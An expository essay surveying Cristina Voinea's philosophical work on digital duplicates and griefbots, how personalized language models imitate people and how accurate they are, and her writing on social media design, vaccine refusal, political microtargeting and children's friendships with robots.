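# Cristina Voinea on Personalized Language Models, Digital Duplicates and Moral Responsibility

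## Who is Cristina Voinea, and what is a digital duplicate?

Cristina Voinea is a philosopher who works on the ethics of digital technology and artificial intelligence. She is a Senior Research Fellow at the Uehiro Oxford Institute, a centre for practical ethics at the University of Oxford. Much of her recent writing concerns digital duplicates, which are AI models that emulate a particular person, living or dead. She also writes about how digital technology affects people's character and choices, and about who is responsible for what AI systems do.

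She received her doctorate from the University of Bucharest in 2019, according to an earlier University of Oxford profile. In 2016, while still at Bucharest, she had already given a talk called *Designing for conviviality* at a workshop for Oxford's ethicists and Bucharest's Research Centre in Applied Ethics. From 2023 to 2025 she held a Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship, a European Union research grant, for a project on well-being in the digital world. Her current Uehiro Oxford Institute profile lists a co-authored book on the ethics of personalizing language models. As of September 2026 the book was still under contract, so for now readers have to piece together her views from papers.

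Nearly all of those papers have several authors, so it is hard to say which ideas are hers alone. Her most frequent co-authors are Sebastian Porsdam Mann, at the University of Copenhagen, and Brian Earp and Julian Savulescu, who both have posts in Oxford and Singapore. Christopher Register is another Oxford colleague. Mihaela Constantinescu, Constantin Vică and Anda Zahiu, from Bucharest, joined her on a 23-author paper about the ethics of digital duplicates.

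*Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026) defines duplicates as AI simulations of individual minds. Depending on its training, a duplicate can reproduce "aspects or signs" of someone's psychology, values and way of communicating. People have proposed using duplicates to teach, comfort the bereaved, help with medical decisions and continue unfinished creative work. An earlier paper that Voinea co-wrote, *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* (Iglesias, Earp and colleagues, 2024), used the term "digital doppelgänger" and was more explicit about the limits. It described a doppelgänger as mimicking whatever can be expressed in language, including a person's style, decisions, moral judgments and recall of memories. Lifelike robot bodies were still at an early stage.

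### How a language model comes to imitate one person

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, or parameters, to bring its predictions closer to the real text. After enough repetitions, the model writes fluently. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) describes two ways to make such a general-purpose model imitate one person.

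The first method is fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training the model on the person's own text (messages, emails, essays, transcripts). This changes the model's parameters, so the person's tone, style and preferences become part of the model. The alternative, retrieval-augmented generation, leaves the parameters unchanged. The developer stores the person's documents in a searchable collection, and each time a user asks something, the system looks up relevant passages for the model to use in its answer. Fine-tuning is better for reproducing how a person talks and retrieval for what the person said or did, and developers can combine them. A cruder option, if the material is short enough, is to paste all of it into the prompt.

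A digital duplicate can't answer a question reliably when its personal data lacks the answer. Annoni and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a duplicate of the philosopher Derek Parfit, a keen photographer, for his favourite place to take pictures. If the data doesn't indicate one, the model will either respond that the answer is unavailable or generate a plausible guess from its general training. The user may not be able to tell such a guess from something Parfit actually said.

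The data a developer needs depends on the duplicate's purpose. In *Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity*, Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) distinguish task-specific duplicates from relational ones. A task-specific duplicate does one job, such as drafting academic prose in a scholar's style or predicting which treatment an incapacitated patient would want. To imitate the scholar's prose, the developer would fine-tune on their published work and leave out messages to a partner or friends. A relational duplicate has to take someone's place in a relationship. It should share memories, make jokes and give advice as that person would, so the developer needs the person's text messages, private emails, letters, voice messages, social media posts and diary entries. Griefbots, which imitate the dead for those who miss them, are relational duplicates.

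Even a large amount of such data captures only some sides of a person. Voinea and colleagues give the example of a grandfather. A duplicate that learned from his conversations with a grandchild would differ from one that learned from his conversations with his drinking buddies, and neither would contain what he never told anyone. One person could therefore have several duplicates, each true to a different relationship. Voinea and colleagues consider merging them into a single "super-model", but they doubt that anyone would want it, because a merged duplicate of a grandmother might answer her grandchildren the way she once talked to her lovers.

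Annoni and colleagues object that this reduces a person to a set of "context-bound outputs", when a real person is one agent who carries the same values from work to home. They also read Voinea and colleagues as assuming that no duplicate could ever be unified in this way. That reading isn't quite right, because Voinea and colleagues treat a merged model as conceivable and give reasons against building one. Annoni and colleagues concede that the best developers can do at present is run separate versions for separate contexts and coordinate them from outside, so the two sides agree about the current technology. The objection is a good one against calling the grandchild's version a twin of the grandfather, but Voinea and colleagues don't call it that.

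### How accurate the imitations are

The figure cited most often in this literature, 85%, comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,052 Americans, chosen to be representative of the country, and had an AI interviewer talk with each of them for two hours about their lives and opinions. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. They then gave the participants and their simulations the same tests: 177 questions from the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), a personality questionnaire, five economic games and five behavioural experiments.

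People do not always give the same answer twice, so the participants repeated the tests two weeks later. On the survey they matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. The simulations matched the participants' answers 68.85% of the time. The 85% is the second number divided by the first:

68.85 ÷ 81.25 ≈ 0.85

So the raw accuracy was about 69%, where random guessing would have scored 27%. That is a good result, but the simulations did not get 85 answers in 100 right. Voinea and colleagues report "almost 85% accuracy" and call it comparable to people's own consistency over time, but people matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time, 12 points more than the simulations did. Register, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) repeat the mistake in *Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices*, a later paper that Voinea co-wrote. Voinea and colleagues also write that Park and colleagues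 trained a model on the interviews, when the interviews only went into the prompt. The accuracy error does little damage to an argument about how duplicates affect the people who talk to them, but it matters more for Register and colleagues, who want simulations good enough to forecast how someone would respond to a life-changing decision.

Much of the 69% accuracy was achievable without knowing anything very personal about the participants. Simulations that had only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology reached a normalized score of 71%, compared with 85% with the interview. In the economic games, the interviews did not significantly reduce error.

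Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026) put the idea to a harder test in *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*. They started from a public dataset in which Americans had answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences, and they put each person's answers into a model's prompt to make that person's "twin". Then they invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, ranging from privacy preferences to news sharing. Some of the material was unpublished, so it could not have been in the model's training data, which is an advantage over the General Social Survey.

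Peng and colleagues scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six, so its accuracy is 0.833. They also measured correlation across people, which shows whether the twins' answers predict who will score higher than whom.

| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation with the real people |
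|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question alone | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500-plus answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding hundreds of personal answers to 14 demographic facts barely improved accuracy, and the difference was not statistically significant. The answers raised the correlation to 0.2, which is still weak. Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, but they computed them across questions for each person, which does not measure how well people can be told apart.

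Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors and described five distortions. The first is insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins' answers varied less than people's did and were closer to the generic model's answers than to those of the people they stood for. Second, where twins did differ from the generic model, they relied on demographic stereotypes. Third, twins showed representation bias, since they were more accurate for political moderates and for people with more education and income. Fourth, they showed ideological bias, expressing more trust in other people and less concern about hiring by algorithm than their human counterparts did. Fifth, they were hyper-rational, showing knowledge their originals lacked and avoiding mistakes their originals made. The team had not planned these analyses in advance, so the findings are well supported but not confirmed.

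Park and colleagues have since rewritten their paper around these distortions, using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and adding survey answers to the interviews. The simulations now agree with the person they represent 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time, which reverses the first distortion. On eight measures of distortion, the richer data closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between demographics-only simulations and real people. It did not reduce hyper-rationality, and in the economic games the average player's choice predicted a person's choices at least as well as any prompted simulation did. Simulations built from the interview alone scored 69.4% on the survey, hardly more than in 2024, despite the newer model.

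All of this concerns questionnaires and games, but a relational duplicate has to hold a conversation with someone who knew the original. In *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value*, Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) mention a suitable test, the "Personalized Turing Test", which a chatbot passes if even close friends and family might mistake its words for the person's own. The nearest thing to a real trial is a 2024 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues, which Annoni and colleagues describe. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings, put ten questions to both Dennett and the model, and asked readers to pick out Dennett's answers. Experts on Dennett and readers of a philosophy blog largely could. That model is now several generations old, and a philosopher's published prose is very different from a family's text messages, so the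 result is weak evidence about what a griefbot could do today.

### Twin, SIM or something else

Companies and many academics call these systems "digital twins". The term comes from engineering, where it means a virtual model of a physical object that is continuously updated with data from that object. Annoni and colleagues point out that, by this standard, a car's dashboard display counts as a twin if it updates from the car's sensors, but a perfect, static 3D model of the car does not. A chatbot trained on someone's old emails looks more like the static model.

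Voinea, Porsdam Mann and Earp reject the term "digital twin" in *Digital Twins or AI SIMs?* (2025), for a different reason. In the passages that Annoni and colleagues quote, they argue that "twin" fails to capture what is distinctive about these models, which is that they simulate a specific individual's psychology. The developer of a duplicate is aiming at "that specific person, not a closely related but distinct individual" such as a twin. They propose "AI SIM" instead, short for AI Simulation of an Individual Mind. Register and colleagues later wrote that an AI SIM should capture a person's particular combination of attitudes, beliefs, values, preferences and personality.

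Jurčys, Fenwick and Minssen (2026), in *From AI SIM to AI Twinning*, welcome the new term "AI SIM" but think a single label is too static. They would place systems on a spectrum from imitation through simulation and emulation to replication, with the ethical questions becoming more complex along the way. They think "AI SIM" describes what the systems are now, while the spectrum helps to show what they may become and how to govern them. This is a sensible way to think about regulation, provided that someone can tell where a given system sits on the spectrum. Judging by the evidence from Peng and colleagues, today's systems are nowhere near replication.

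Annoni and colleagues also want to drop "twin", but because they think it wildly overstates the link between the model and the person, whereas Voinea, Porsdam Mann and Earp think it understates that link. Annoni and colleagues say "twin" could mean that the system's output resembles what the person would say, that the system also draws on the person's whole stock of memories and experience and acts as one coherent agent, or, most demandingly, that it has an inner life like the person's. They conclude that current systems are not twins in any of these senses, and they worry that "AI SIM" also implies too much psychological fidelity. They prefer comparisons with an actor playing a role, or the deliberately unromantic term "linguistic pattern engine".

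Annoni and colleagues make their strongest case on the second and third meanings. Voinea and colleagues would not dispute the third, since they deny in their 2025 paper on doppelgängers that LLMs have the motives and lived experience behind human speech. On the first meaning, Annoni and colleagues are too quick. They begin by asking only that the output be recognisable as something the person could plausibly have said, but then fail the Dennett model because experts could tell its output from Dennett's, which is a much stricter test. Their complaint about "AI SIM" is right in one respect, because the quoted passages speak of simulating "aspects" of a psychology without specifying which. The definition from Register and colleagues does specify them, but only as what an AI SIM aims to capture, and the experiments show that this aim is far from being met.

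Even the new name's inventors do not use it consistently. Porsdam Mann and Earp also co-wrote *Who Owns My AI Twin?* (Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues, 2026), which argues that people should own the "AI twins" made from their data and describes those twins as "intimate extensions of the individual". Researchers could test which label misleads users least by giving people the same chatbot under different names. Annoni and colleagues call for such research, but the experiment they cite on the power of metaphor is about crime. People who read about crime as a "virus" favoured social reform, while those who read about it as a "predator" favoured tougher enforcement.

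## What can a digital duplicate preserve or replace?

Some people want medicine to extend human life past its current natural limit of about 120 years. In *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension*, Samuel Iglesias, Voinea and five colleagues argue that these people want to prolong their existence as persons, with experiences, projects and relationships. They doubt that people want to extend biological life for its own sake.

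According to the paper, people may want this so that they can go on having experiences, leave a mark on the world, or keep supporting those they love. Iglesias and colleagues think a digital duplicate can't help with the first aim but could partly serve the other two. They assume current language models are not conscious, citing the philosopher David Chalmers, who notes that the models lack features, such as unified agency, that leading theories of consciousness require. At best, then, a duplicate would be what philosophers call a zombie, which behaves like a person but has no inner life.

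### Would the duplicate be you?

The paper starts from Derek Parfit's argument that what matters in survival is Relation R, a chain of memories, beliefs, desires and character traits that links someone today to someone later, rather than strict identity over time. Parfit imagined a teleporter that scans a traveller's body, destroys it and builds an exact copy on Mars. The copy remembers stepping into the machine. Parfit thought the traveller had survived in the way that matters, and could rationally care about the copy's future as their own. The philosopher Jeff McMahan calls this egoistic concern.

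McMahan doubted that Relation R is enough to fully justify concern for a future self. In one of his cases, a soldier faces a mission that means certain death, and his superiors let him make a perfect biological copy of himself and choose which of the two goes. McMahan expects most people to send the copy. In another case, a nuclear missile will strike in a minute, leaving just enough time to create a copy in Alaska, and he thinks most people would rather leave a copy than nothing. McMahan concluded that the physical continuity of the brain, which Iglesias and colleagues call Relation B, matters too. They take the missile case to show that a copy with a different brain still deserves some concern.

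They then change the case so that the copying machine is broken and the only backup is a "Duplicator", which trains a language model on everything you have ever written or said. The model would reproduce your memories, beliefs and manner without experiencing any of them. They call this weaker link Relation D and ask whether you would have any reason, for your own sake, to press the button. They are unsure, but tentatively rank B as the strongest ground for concern, R next and D last. All three come in degrees, however, so a strong Relation D might outweigh a very weak B or R.

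Iglesias and colleagues' main example is a novelist with Alzheimer's disease who has written 80% of her last book. She trains a model on all her work, writes a detailed outline of the ending, and asks her spouse to run the model after her death. If she would have endorsed the result, they think it fair to say that she finished the novel, though in a second-best way. She might do better to spend her lucid months training the model than rushing to finish the book.

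This works because her wish for a finished novel, like a wish for one's side to win a war, can be fulfilled after she dies. A wish to see Halley's Comet in old age can't be, because the person must be conscious when it returns. The argument also assumes that events after death can make a life go better or worse, which is controversial among philosophers.

This shows that a duplicate could serve someone's aims, but not that anyone should identify with it. If the novelist had left her outline to a gifted former student, the student might have finished the book equally well, and nobody would say that the novelist lived on as the student. Relation D seems to matter here only because it makes the model good at finishing the book. Iglesias and colleagues can accept this because they take no position on whether a duplicate extends the person. They claim only that it secures some of the goods of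 a longer life. It would still be hard to tell whether the model had succeeded, because the test is whether the novelist would have endorsed the ending, and by then nobody can ask her.

The paper compares a relationship with a duplicate to one with a partner in a coma. Iglesias and colleagues suggest it would be wrongheaded to tell a spouse who still loves that partner that the relationship has no value. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the partner in the coma is still the person the spouse married, while the duplicate is a product made from that person's words.

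### Companies that control the dead

The *American Journal of Bioethics* published the paper with a set of commentaries. In one of them, *The Specter of Corporate Necromancy*, Zohny (2025) objects that the Duplicator case assumes the technology is safe. Iglesias and colleagues stipulate that the machine keeps private data private, but a real duplicate would stay on a company's servers for decades. The company could use a dead mother's voice to advertise to her children, or make the duplicate endorse causes she opposed. Keeping the system offline wouldn't fully solve the problem, because anyone who could talk to it for long enough could train a copy on its answers. Even an honest company would have to update the software, and each update might move the duplicate further from the original.

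Zohny then uses the paper's own premise to argue that being obliterated by the missile might be the better choice. If events after death can benefit someone, they can also harm them, and a duplicate that lasts forever exposes its original to harm without limit.

Anyone who accepts the posthumous benefits must also count these posthumous harms. But Zohny overstates how much a person avoids by refusing to make a duplicate. His examples of exploitation are an advertisement that showed Fred Astaire dancing with a vacuum cleaner and a film in which producers digitally cast James Dean decades after his death. Neither man had made a duplicate, and companies could build one from the emails and recordings that most people leave behind. The force of the objection also depends on how long the duplicate lasts. A duplicate that talks to the novelist's grandchildren for fifty years is exposed to all the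 harms Zohny describes, but her spouse could instead run the model once and delete it.

D'Alessandro, Ford and Yankoski raise a different objection in *I Contain Multitudes*. They read Iglesias and colleagues as expecting each person to have one all-purpose duplicate, which they think is unlikely. A system that knew everything about someone would attract hackers, who might learn a lot just by noticing which questions it refused to answer. People also want incompatible things from duplicates. A young widow might want her husband's duplicate to age with her, while a historian would want it to stay the same. D'Alessandro and colleagues therefore predict at least four types: a family heirloom, a public legacy for admirers, a research archive and a "project surrogate" that carries on someone's work.

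D'Alessandro and colleagues are right about the Duplicator, which pools all of a person's data and relies on a filter to keep the spouse's messages from the boss. Voinea herself moved away from this design in the 2025 paper on doppelgängers, where she doubts that anyone would want a merged duplicate. Splitting the duplicate up doesn't weaken the claim about goods, since a project surrogate can finish the novel and an heirloom can talk to the family. But it does make egoistic concern harder to defend, because, as D'Alessandro and colleagues ask, which of these fragments would be most "us"? Relation D gives no obvious answer.

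### Do duplicates make people less valuable?

If a person can have several duplicates, or millions, the original may seem less special. Danaher and Nyholm (2024), in *Digital Duplicates and the Scarcity Problem*, distinguish two ways in which a person is scarce. Instrumental scarcity is the inability to serve many ends at once. A teacher can be in only one classroom at a time, and duplicates could ease that limit. Intrinsic scarcity is the fact that nobody else is you. Even an identical twin who shared your whole life couldn't replace you, and neither can a chatbot. They conclude that duplicates may erode instrumental scarcity, with very mixed effects on value, but do not reduce intrinsic scarcity and may even heighten it.

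Voinea and colleagues replied in 2024 that this leaves out relationships. They introduced the idea of relational scarcity, the limits on how many meaningful relationships someone can have and how deep they can be. Duplicates could ease the limit on number. An influencer's duplicate can chat with thousands of followers, and a grandchild's duplicate might keep a lonely grandparent company between video calls. These exchanges have instrumental value, such as entertainment, advice or comfort. But Voinea and colleagues hold that a relationship has intrinsic value only if both partners consciously experience it together. If a duplicate stands in for me in my friendship with Eve, I experience nothing, and Eve is talking to an imitation. A duplicate can help deepen our friendship only indirectly, by handling routine contacts so that I have more time for Eve.

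The conclusion is plausible, but the argument for it depends little on scarcity. Voinea and colleagues define the limit on depth in terms of time, attention and emotional energy, then argue that duplicates can't directly relax it because they lack consciousness. On their account, shared experience gives the friendship with Eve its value, and it would do so even if I had unlimited time for friends. They also assume that people would spend the time saved on close relationships, but an influencer might use it to acquire more followers.

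In *There is No Scarcity Problem*, Lundgren (2024) argues that the thesis that duplicates make people less valuable by making them less scarce "has no support". In *Avatars and the value of human uniqueness*, Sweeney (2024) agrees that duplicates can't make anyone less scarce but thinks they can still undermine the value of being unique. Nyholm (2024) replied to both Lundgren and Voinea and colleagues in *Digital Duplicates and Personal Scarcity*, where he describes the original interest as the value of particular people "as unique individuals and as scarce resources". On that description, relational scarcity adds a topic to the debate without refuting the original argument, because Voinea and colleagues ask about the value of relationships rather than the value of individual people, which was Danaher and Nyholm's subject.

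### Griefbots and the people who use them

Voinea and colleagues allowed one exception. When one partner has died, a duplicate might preserve a "residue" of the relationship's intrinsic value by helping the survivor rehearse shared memories. This idea goes back to Voinea's solo essay *On Grief and Griefbots*, which appeared on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog in 2023 and in the journal *Think* in 2024.

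The essay begins with what grief is for. Voinea sides with more recent work that treats grief as learning, rather than with ancient philosophers, who mostly advised people to minimise it. According to the psychologist Mary-Frances O'Connor, the brain still expects the loved one to be around while also remembering the funeral, and it needs time to update its expectations. The philosopher Michael Cholbi adds that people grieve for those whose lives had become part of their own identity, so in grieving they also find out who they are.

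A griefbot could interrupt this learning, because the user knows that the person is dead yet feels their presence. But Voinea also thinks that talking to one might recreate the "we", the part of oneself that the relationship formed, whereas photographs recall only the other person. She writes that hearing her father's manner again could remind her how good it felt to be protected, and that she should protect others in the same way. She wants users to keep some distance from the bot, and designers to build in constant reminders that it has no intentions or consciousness.

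Voinea and colleagues developed this into a fuller theory in their 2025 paper on doppelgängers. The theory centres on practical identity, the values, concerns and commitments by which someone understands and guides their life. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard called it the "description under which you value yourself". Relationships help form this identity, both because being a parent or friend is part of who someone is and because parents and friends shape what a person cares about. People define themselves in dialogue with those who matter to them, and Charles Taylor observed that this dialogue continues after the others have gone. A good practical identity is one a person can live in comfortably, which the philosopher Emily Postan calls "inhabitable".

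A death can leave people unable to live out an identity that depended on the person who died. Some bereaved parents, for example, feel like a parent and not like a parent at the same time. As a first benefit, Voinea and colleagues propose that a griefbot could help restore a coherent identity by giving the bereaved time to revise the relationship instead of losing it all at once. They cite research on "continuing bonds", such as visiting a grave or talking to the dead in imagination, which can help people adjust. They also quote a woman who used a bot of her mother to "refresh my memory, so that I could connect with the memory".

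The other benefit is continuity of values. A teenager whose father dies may slowly forget how his guidance felt, and with it some of what he taught her to care about. Cholbi objects that letters and videos do this better, and that a griefbot's endless output could overwhelm the few memories a mourner needs. Voinea and colleagues answer that users can choose which data to include, and that the purpose is to remember who *we* were because of the dead.

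The first harm is what they call identity stasis. People normally revise their values and plans after a loss, and a griefbot that is always available, patient and agreeable could stop them from doing so. It repeats one idealised version of the relationship, whereas a living relationship would have changed. This harm is more specific than the common worry about emotional dependence, since someone could function well and still organise their life around a role that no longer exists. It also creates a problem for the reply to Cholbi, because the more carefully a daughter selects her father's best moments for the training data, the more idealised his duplicate becomes.

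The second harm, identity subversion, concerns the company behind the bot. Voinea and colleagues imagine a girl with weight problems who talks to a duplicate of her dead mother, which one day recommends a slimming tea. Such manipulation could gradually change her values and how she sees herself. Parents also shape their children's values, but a parent usually loves the child and has a stake in how things turn out. Voinea's 2023 essay gave this danger a few sentences about advertising and manipulation. By 2025 it was one of two main harms, and the recommendations had become stricter. Voinea and colleagues suggest that perhaps people should use griefbots only with a trained counsellor or therapist. They want designs that encourage reflection, favour the user's long-term interests over engagement, and refer users to real people for what a bot can't provide.

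There is still little evidence on which effects are common. Research on continuing bonds largely concerns older practices, and *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* (2026) records what people expect of griefbots and calls for studies of long-term use. Researchers at Fudan University interviewed 26 bereaved people who had used griefbots for a month or longer. According to SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026), one woman showed her grandmother's bot a photograph, and it replied with a story about a windy day and a scarf. She couldn't tell whether she had forgotten the event or the bot had invented it. The Oxford philosopher Helena Ward calls this kind of problem "mnemonic distortion".

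The scarf example is a serious problem for the continuity argument, because a bot that can make up a memory can also make up a value. A daughter might loyally preserve advice that her father never gave. Iglesias and colleagues had suggested that a tendency to make things up might even help a duplicate sound human, but it was a drawback for this user. Nor does a user's comfort show that the bot is accurate. Hulick (2026), in *AI 'ghosts' can comfort mourners*, reports on a small study suggesting that emotional fit may matter more than getting facts right. Inaccuracy is less of a problem for the coherence argument, because an imperfect bot could still give someone time to adjust.

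In *Digital Doppelgängers, Grief Bots, and Transformational Challenges*, Kelley and Blumenthal-Barby (2025) doubt that anyone can settle the matter by adding up benefits and harms. They argue that how people grieve partly determines what they have lost. If griefbots became normal, people would grieve differently and might judge griefbots by different standards, which nobody can know in advance. This is a good reason to be modest about long-term forecasts, but it gives less guidance on a case like the slimming tea, which is wrong by any standard people are likely to adopt.

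### The consensus framework

Voinea most recently set out her position with 22 co-authors in *Beyond Deepfakes* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2025), a preprint whose final version was published in July 2026. According to the preprint, the position came out of a meeting of experts in Singapore in September 2025. Her co-authors include D'Alessandro, Nyholm and Sweeney, so the agreement extends to people who had argued with one another in print.

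Hurshman and colleagues treat duplicates as tools for particular contexts and assess them in two tiers. The basic considerations are harm (whether a use does damage) and proportionality (whether its benefits justify the risk). Four values support them: information permission, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. The weight of each value can vary between contexts such as medicine and entertainment.

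A woman whose father has died suddenly might want to make a griefbot from the messages he sent her, though he never said whether he would mind. The bot could leave her stuck in her grief or open to manipulation, misrepresent him, and expose anyone he gossiped about. Proportionality then requires comparing the bot with milder options, and Cholbi's point applies here because the daughter could simply reread the messages. A bot that she uses for a few weeks with a counsellor's help is easier to justify than an open-ended subscription.

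She doesn't have her father's permission. Using only messages addressed to her reduces the problem, but agreeing to let her read his words isn't agreeing to let a machine imitate him. She can do better on the other values. For transparency and authenticity, the system could distinguish what he wrote from what the model generated, which would have helped the woman with the scarf. Appropriate access would mean that only she can use it. The University of Cambridge describes proposals by Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska that would also bar advertising and provide a dignified way to retire such bots. A more public use would need a new assessment. *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O'Grady, 2026) describes a family who made an AI-generated statement depicting a dead brother for a court, where the stakes were no longer private.

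On this reading, the framework would probably allow the daughter's private, temporary bot and reject a company's permanent one that carries advertising. Other views would restrict her more. Danaher and Nyholm had earlier proposed five conditions for an acceptable duplicate. According to Fenwick and Jurcys (2025), in Tech Policy Press's *digital twins demand a new social contract*, the consent condition rules out duplication without authorisation. *"Hollow Pursuits" and the Right Not to Be Simulated* (2026) bases its objection on a person's authority over whether they are simulated, so it does not need to show harm.

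The flexible approach seems better when the father left no instructions, because silence is weak evidence of objection and the daughter's need may be great. It is less convincing if he had said no, because a clear refusal should settle the matter, and a framework in which the weight of permission varies with context doesn't by itself guarantee this.

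## How do digital technologies shape people's character and choices?

In the slimming-tea example, a company uses a griefbot to change what a girl wants and how she sees herself. Voinea makes a similar complaint about social media, which reaches far more people than griefbots. But she thinks AI systems could help people understand themselves and reason better about moral questions, if developers design them for that purpose.

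### Social media as a slot machine

The complaint rests on the idea of an attentional scaffold, which Voinea, Marin and Vică (2024) introduce in *Digital Slot Machines*. An attentional scaffold is a designed object or process that steers people's attention and so helps or hinders them in pursuing their goals. A birthday reminder is a helpful one. A hostile scaffold works against its user's interests and for someone else's, usually its designer's. A supermarket layout that draws shoppers away from their lists and towards impulse purchases is hostile. A broken GPS device that sends a driver the wrong way isn't hostile, because nobody designed it to exploit drivers.

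The slot machine is the classic example of a hostile scaffold. It pays out unpredictably, often enough to keep people playing but not so often that the casino loses money. Such intermittent rewards can create a habit more effectively than predictable ones, even in players who lose overall. Voinea and colleagues think social media offers two kinds of intermittent reward. One is the gripping post that appears every so often as the user scrolls. Ranking algorithms favour posts that people are likely to react to, such as those that provoke anger or awe. The other is approval from other users through likes, shares and comments, which brings people back to check on their own posts.

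As evidence, they cite a Pew survey in which about 36% of American teenagers said they spent too much time on social media, and another survey in which 32% of adults said the same. They also cite an analysis of more than a million posts by over 4,000 people, which found that users behaved as if they were maximising rewards. It supports the point about approval better than the point about scrolling, because it was based on what people posted. The surveys show that a large minority of users are unhappy with their habits, but not that intermittent rewards are the cause.

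The word "hostile" also raises a difficulty. Voinea and colleagues say that the designer's intention separates a hostile scaffold from an accidentally harmful one. Yet they write that the algorithms are made to find whatever increases engagement, not to get anyone addicted. The best reply is probably that a company can't call the harm an accident if it knows many users regret their time on its platform and keeps the design because it is profitable. Voinea and colleagues accept that some people use the same platforms to good effect, so a platform may be hostile to one user and useful to another.

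They would like platforms to stop optimising for engagement, but doubt that this will happen without regulation. In the meantime, they make users responsible for managing their own use and call for digital literacy programmes. This remedy is weak by their own account, since they stress that a company's engineers have a large advantage over one person's self-control.

### Outrage, vaccines and political ads

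Unlike a slot machine, which affects one gambler at a time, social media also lets users affect each other. Voinea and colleagues give the example of moral outrage. Anger narrows attention onto the offender, and users who see others' anger may become angry too and get likes for joining in. They can then become so intent on punishment that they stop asking whether it fits the offence.

*Morality in the anthropocene*, a review article, goes further in its criticism, arguing that endless newsfeeds exploit instincts that evolved in small groups, such as compassion for victims and the urge to punish wrongdoers. Voinea and her co-authors had taken a more favourable view of outrage in 2023, arguing that it divides people but can also inspire collective action and more inclusive moral reform. They considered outrage over harm less antagonistic than outrage over disloyalty or impurity. They also warned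 that people may become disillusioned when online protest changes little offline.

People on social media may be less angry than they seem. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) found that readers inferred more outrage from messages than the writers reported feeling, especially readers who spent more time learning about politics on social media. This misreading led them to see whole groups as more hostile and extreme. The finding is evidence against the idea that social media simply reveals how angry everyone is, but the misreading is another harm for critics to worry about.

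Group identity is also central to Voinea's account of vaccine refusal. In *The moral source of collective irrationality during COVID-19 vaccination campaigns*, Voinea, Marin and Vică (2023) ask why so many people turned down a vaccine that would have protected them. Collective irrationality usually means that individually sensible choices add up to a bad result, as when everyone in a burning building runs for the exit and causes a stampede. They argue that vaccine refusal doesn't fit this pattern, because vaccination was good for the individual as well as for everyone else. Ignorance doesn't fully explain the refusal either, since some people who hesitated had accurate information.

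Voinea and colleagues propose that vaccination had become a moral issue. People who prioritised protecting the vulnerable were more willing to get the vaccine, and those who prioritised liberty or the purity of the body were less willing. Positions on vaccines then became a way to show group loyalty, and social media made such signals more important. But Portugal had the same platforms as Romania and achieved one of the world's highest vaccination rates. They attribute this to Portugal's coherent, depoliticised campaign, whereas in Romania social media filled the gap left by confused news coverage. The comparison suggests that platforms don't cause mass refusal by themselves, though the two countries differ in too many ways to be sure.

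I would expect most refusers to reject the word "irrational", and they would have a point.

Voinea and colleagues use it because the refusers' values harmed the refusers as well as others. But knowingly accepting a health risk for the sake of liberty is irrational only if the person cares more about health than liberty. Voinea and colleagues also note that young, healthy people did not see the disease as a threat to themselves, which weakens the paper's claim that individual and collective interests coincided.

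Voinea's argument about political advertising in *Political Campaigning, Microtargeting, and the Right to Information*, a blog post written ahead of the 2024 elections, concerns people who never see the ads. In microtargeting, a campaign gathers data about voters, builds profiles of them and tests different ads on different groups. Donald Trump's 2016 campaign ran fifty thousand versions of its main ads, many differing only in details such as font size.

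Citizens have a right to information that affects their fundamental interests, such as the news that their tap water is toxic. Voinea argues that voting is one of these interests, so a candidate who shows ads only to selected voters restricts everyone else's right to know what the candidate stands for. People outside the target group may not know that an ad exists, whereas people who ignore a newspaper can still look at it later. She admits that voters have other sources, including television and conversation. Her argument also supports a milder measure than a ban, such as a complete public archive of ads, which would give everyone access while letting campaigns keep targeting.

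### Learning virtue from a robot

In *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development* (2022), Mihaela Constantinescu, Voinea and two colleagues from Bucharest ask whether a robot companion could help a child become a better person. They follow Aristotle, who held that people become good through practice. A person becomes just by repeatedly acting justly, and gradually acquires practical wisdom, the ability to work out what a particular situation requires.

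Aristotle distinguished friendships based on usefulness or pleasure from true friendship, in which good people care about each other for their own sake. A robot can't be a true friend because it isn't a moral agent. Young children can't be true friends either, because their characters aren't yet settled, but their simpler friendships help form those characters. Constantinescu and colleagues therefore conclude that an adult who treats a robot as a true friend lacks practical wisdom, while a child who is kind to one is still learning how to be kind.

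They compare the robot to an imaginary companion, which 65% of children in one study had had by age seven. Both give a child practice in affection and in imagining another point of view. The benefit depends on the robot's design. It should not pretend to return the child's love, and it could tell the child what it can and can't do. Parents and developers must also take responsibility for how children use it. Nobody yet knows the long-term effects, and some children enjoy abusing robots, which would give them practice in cruelty.

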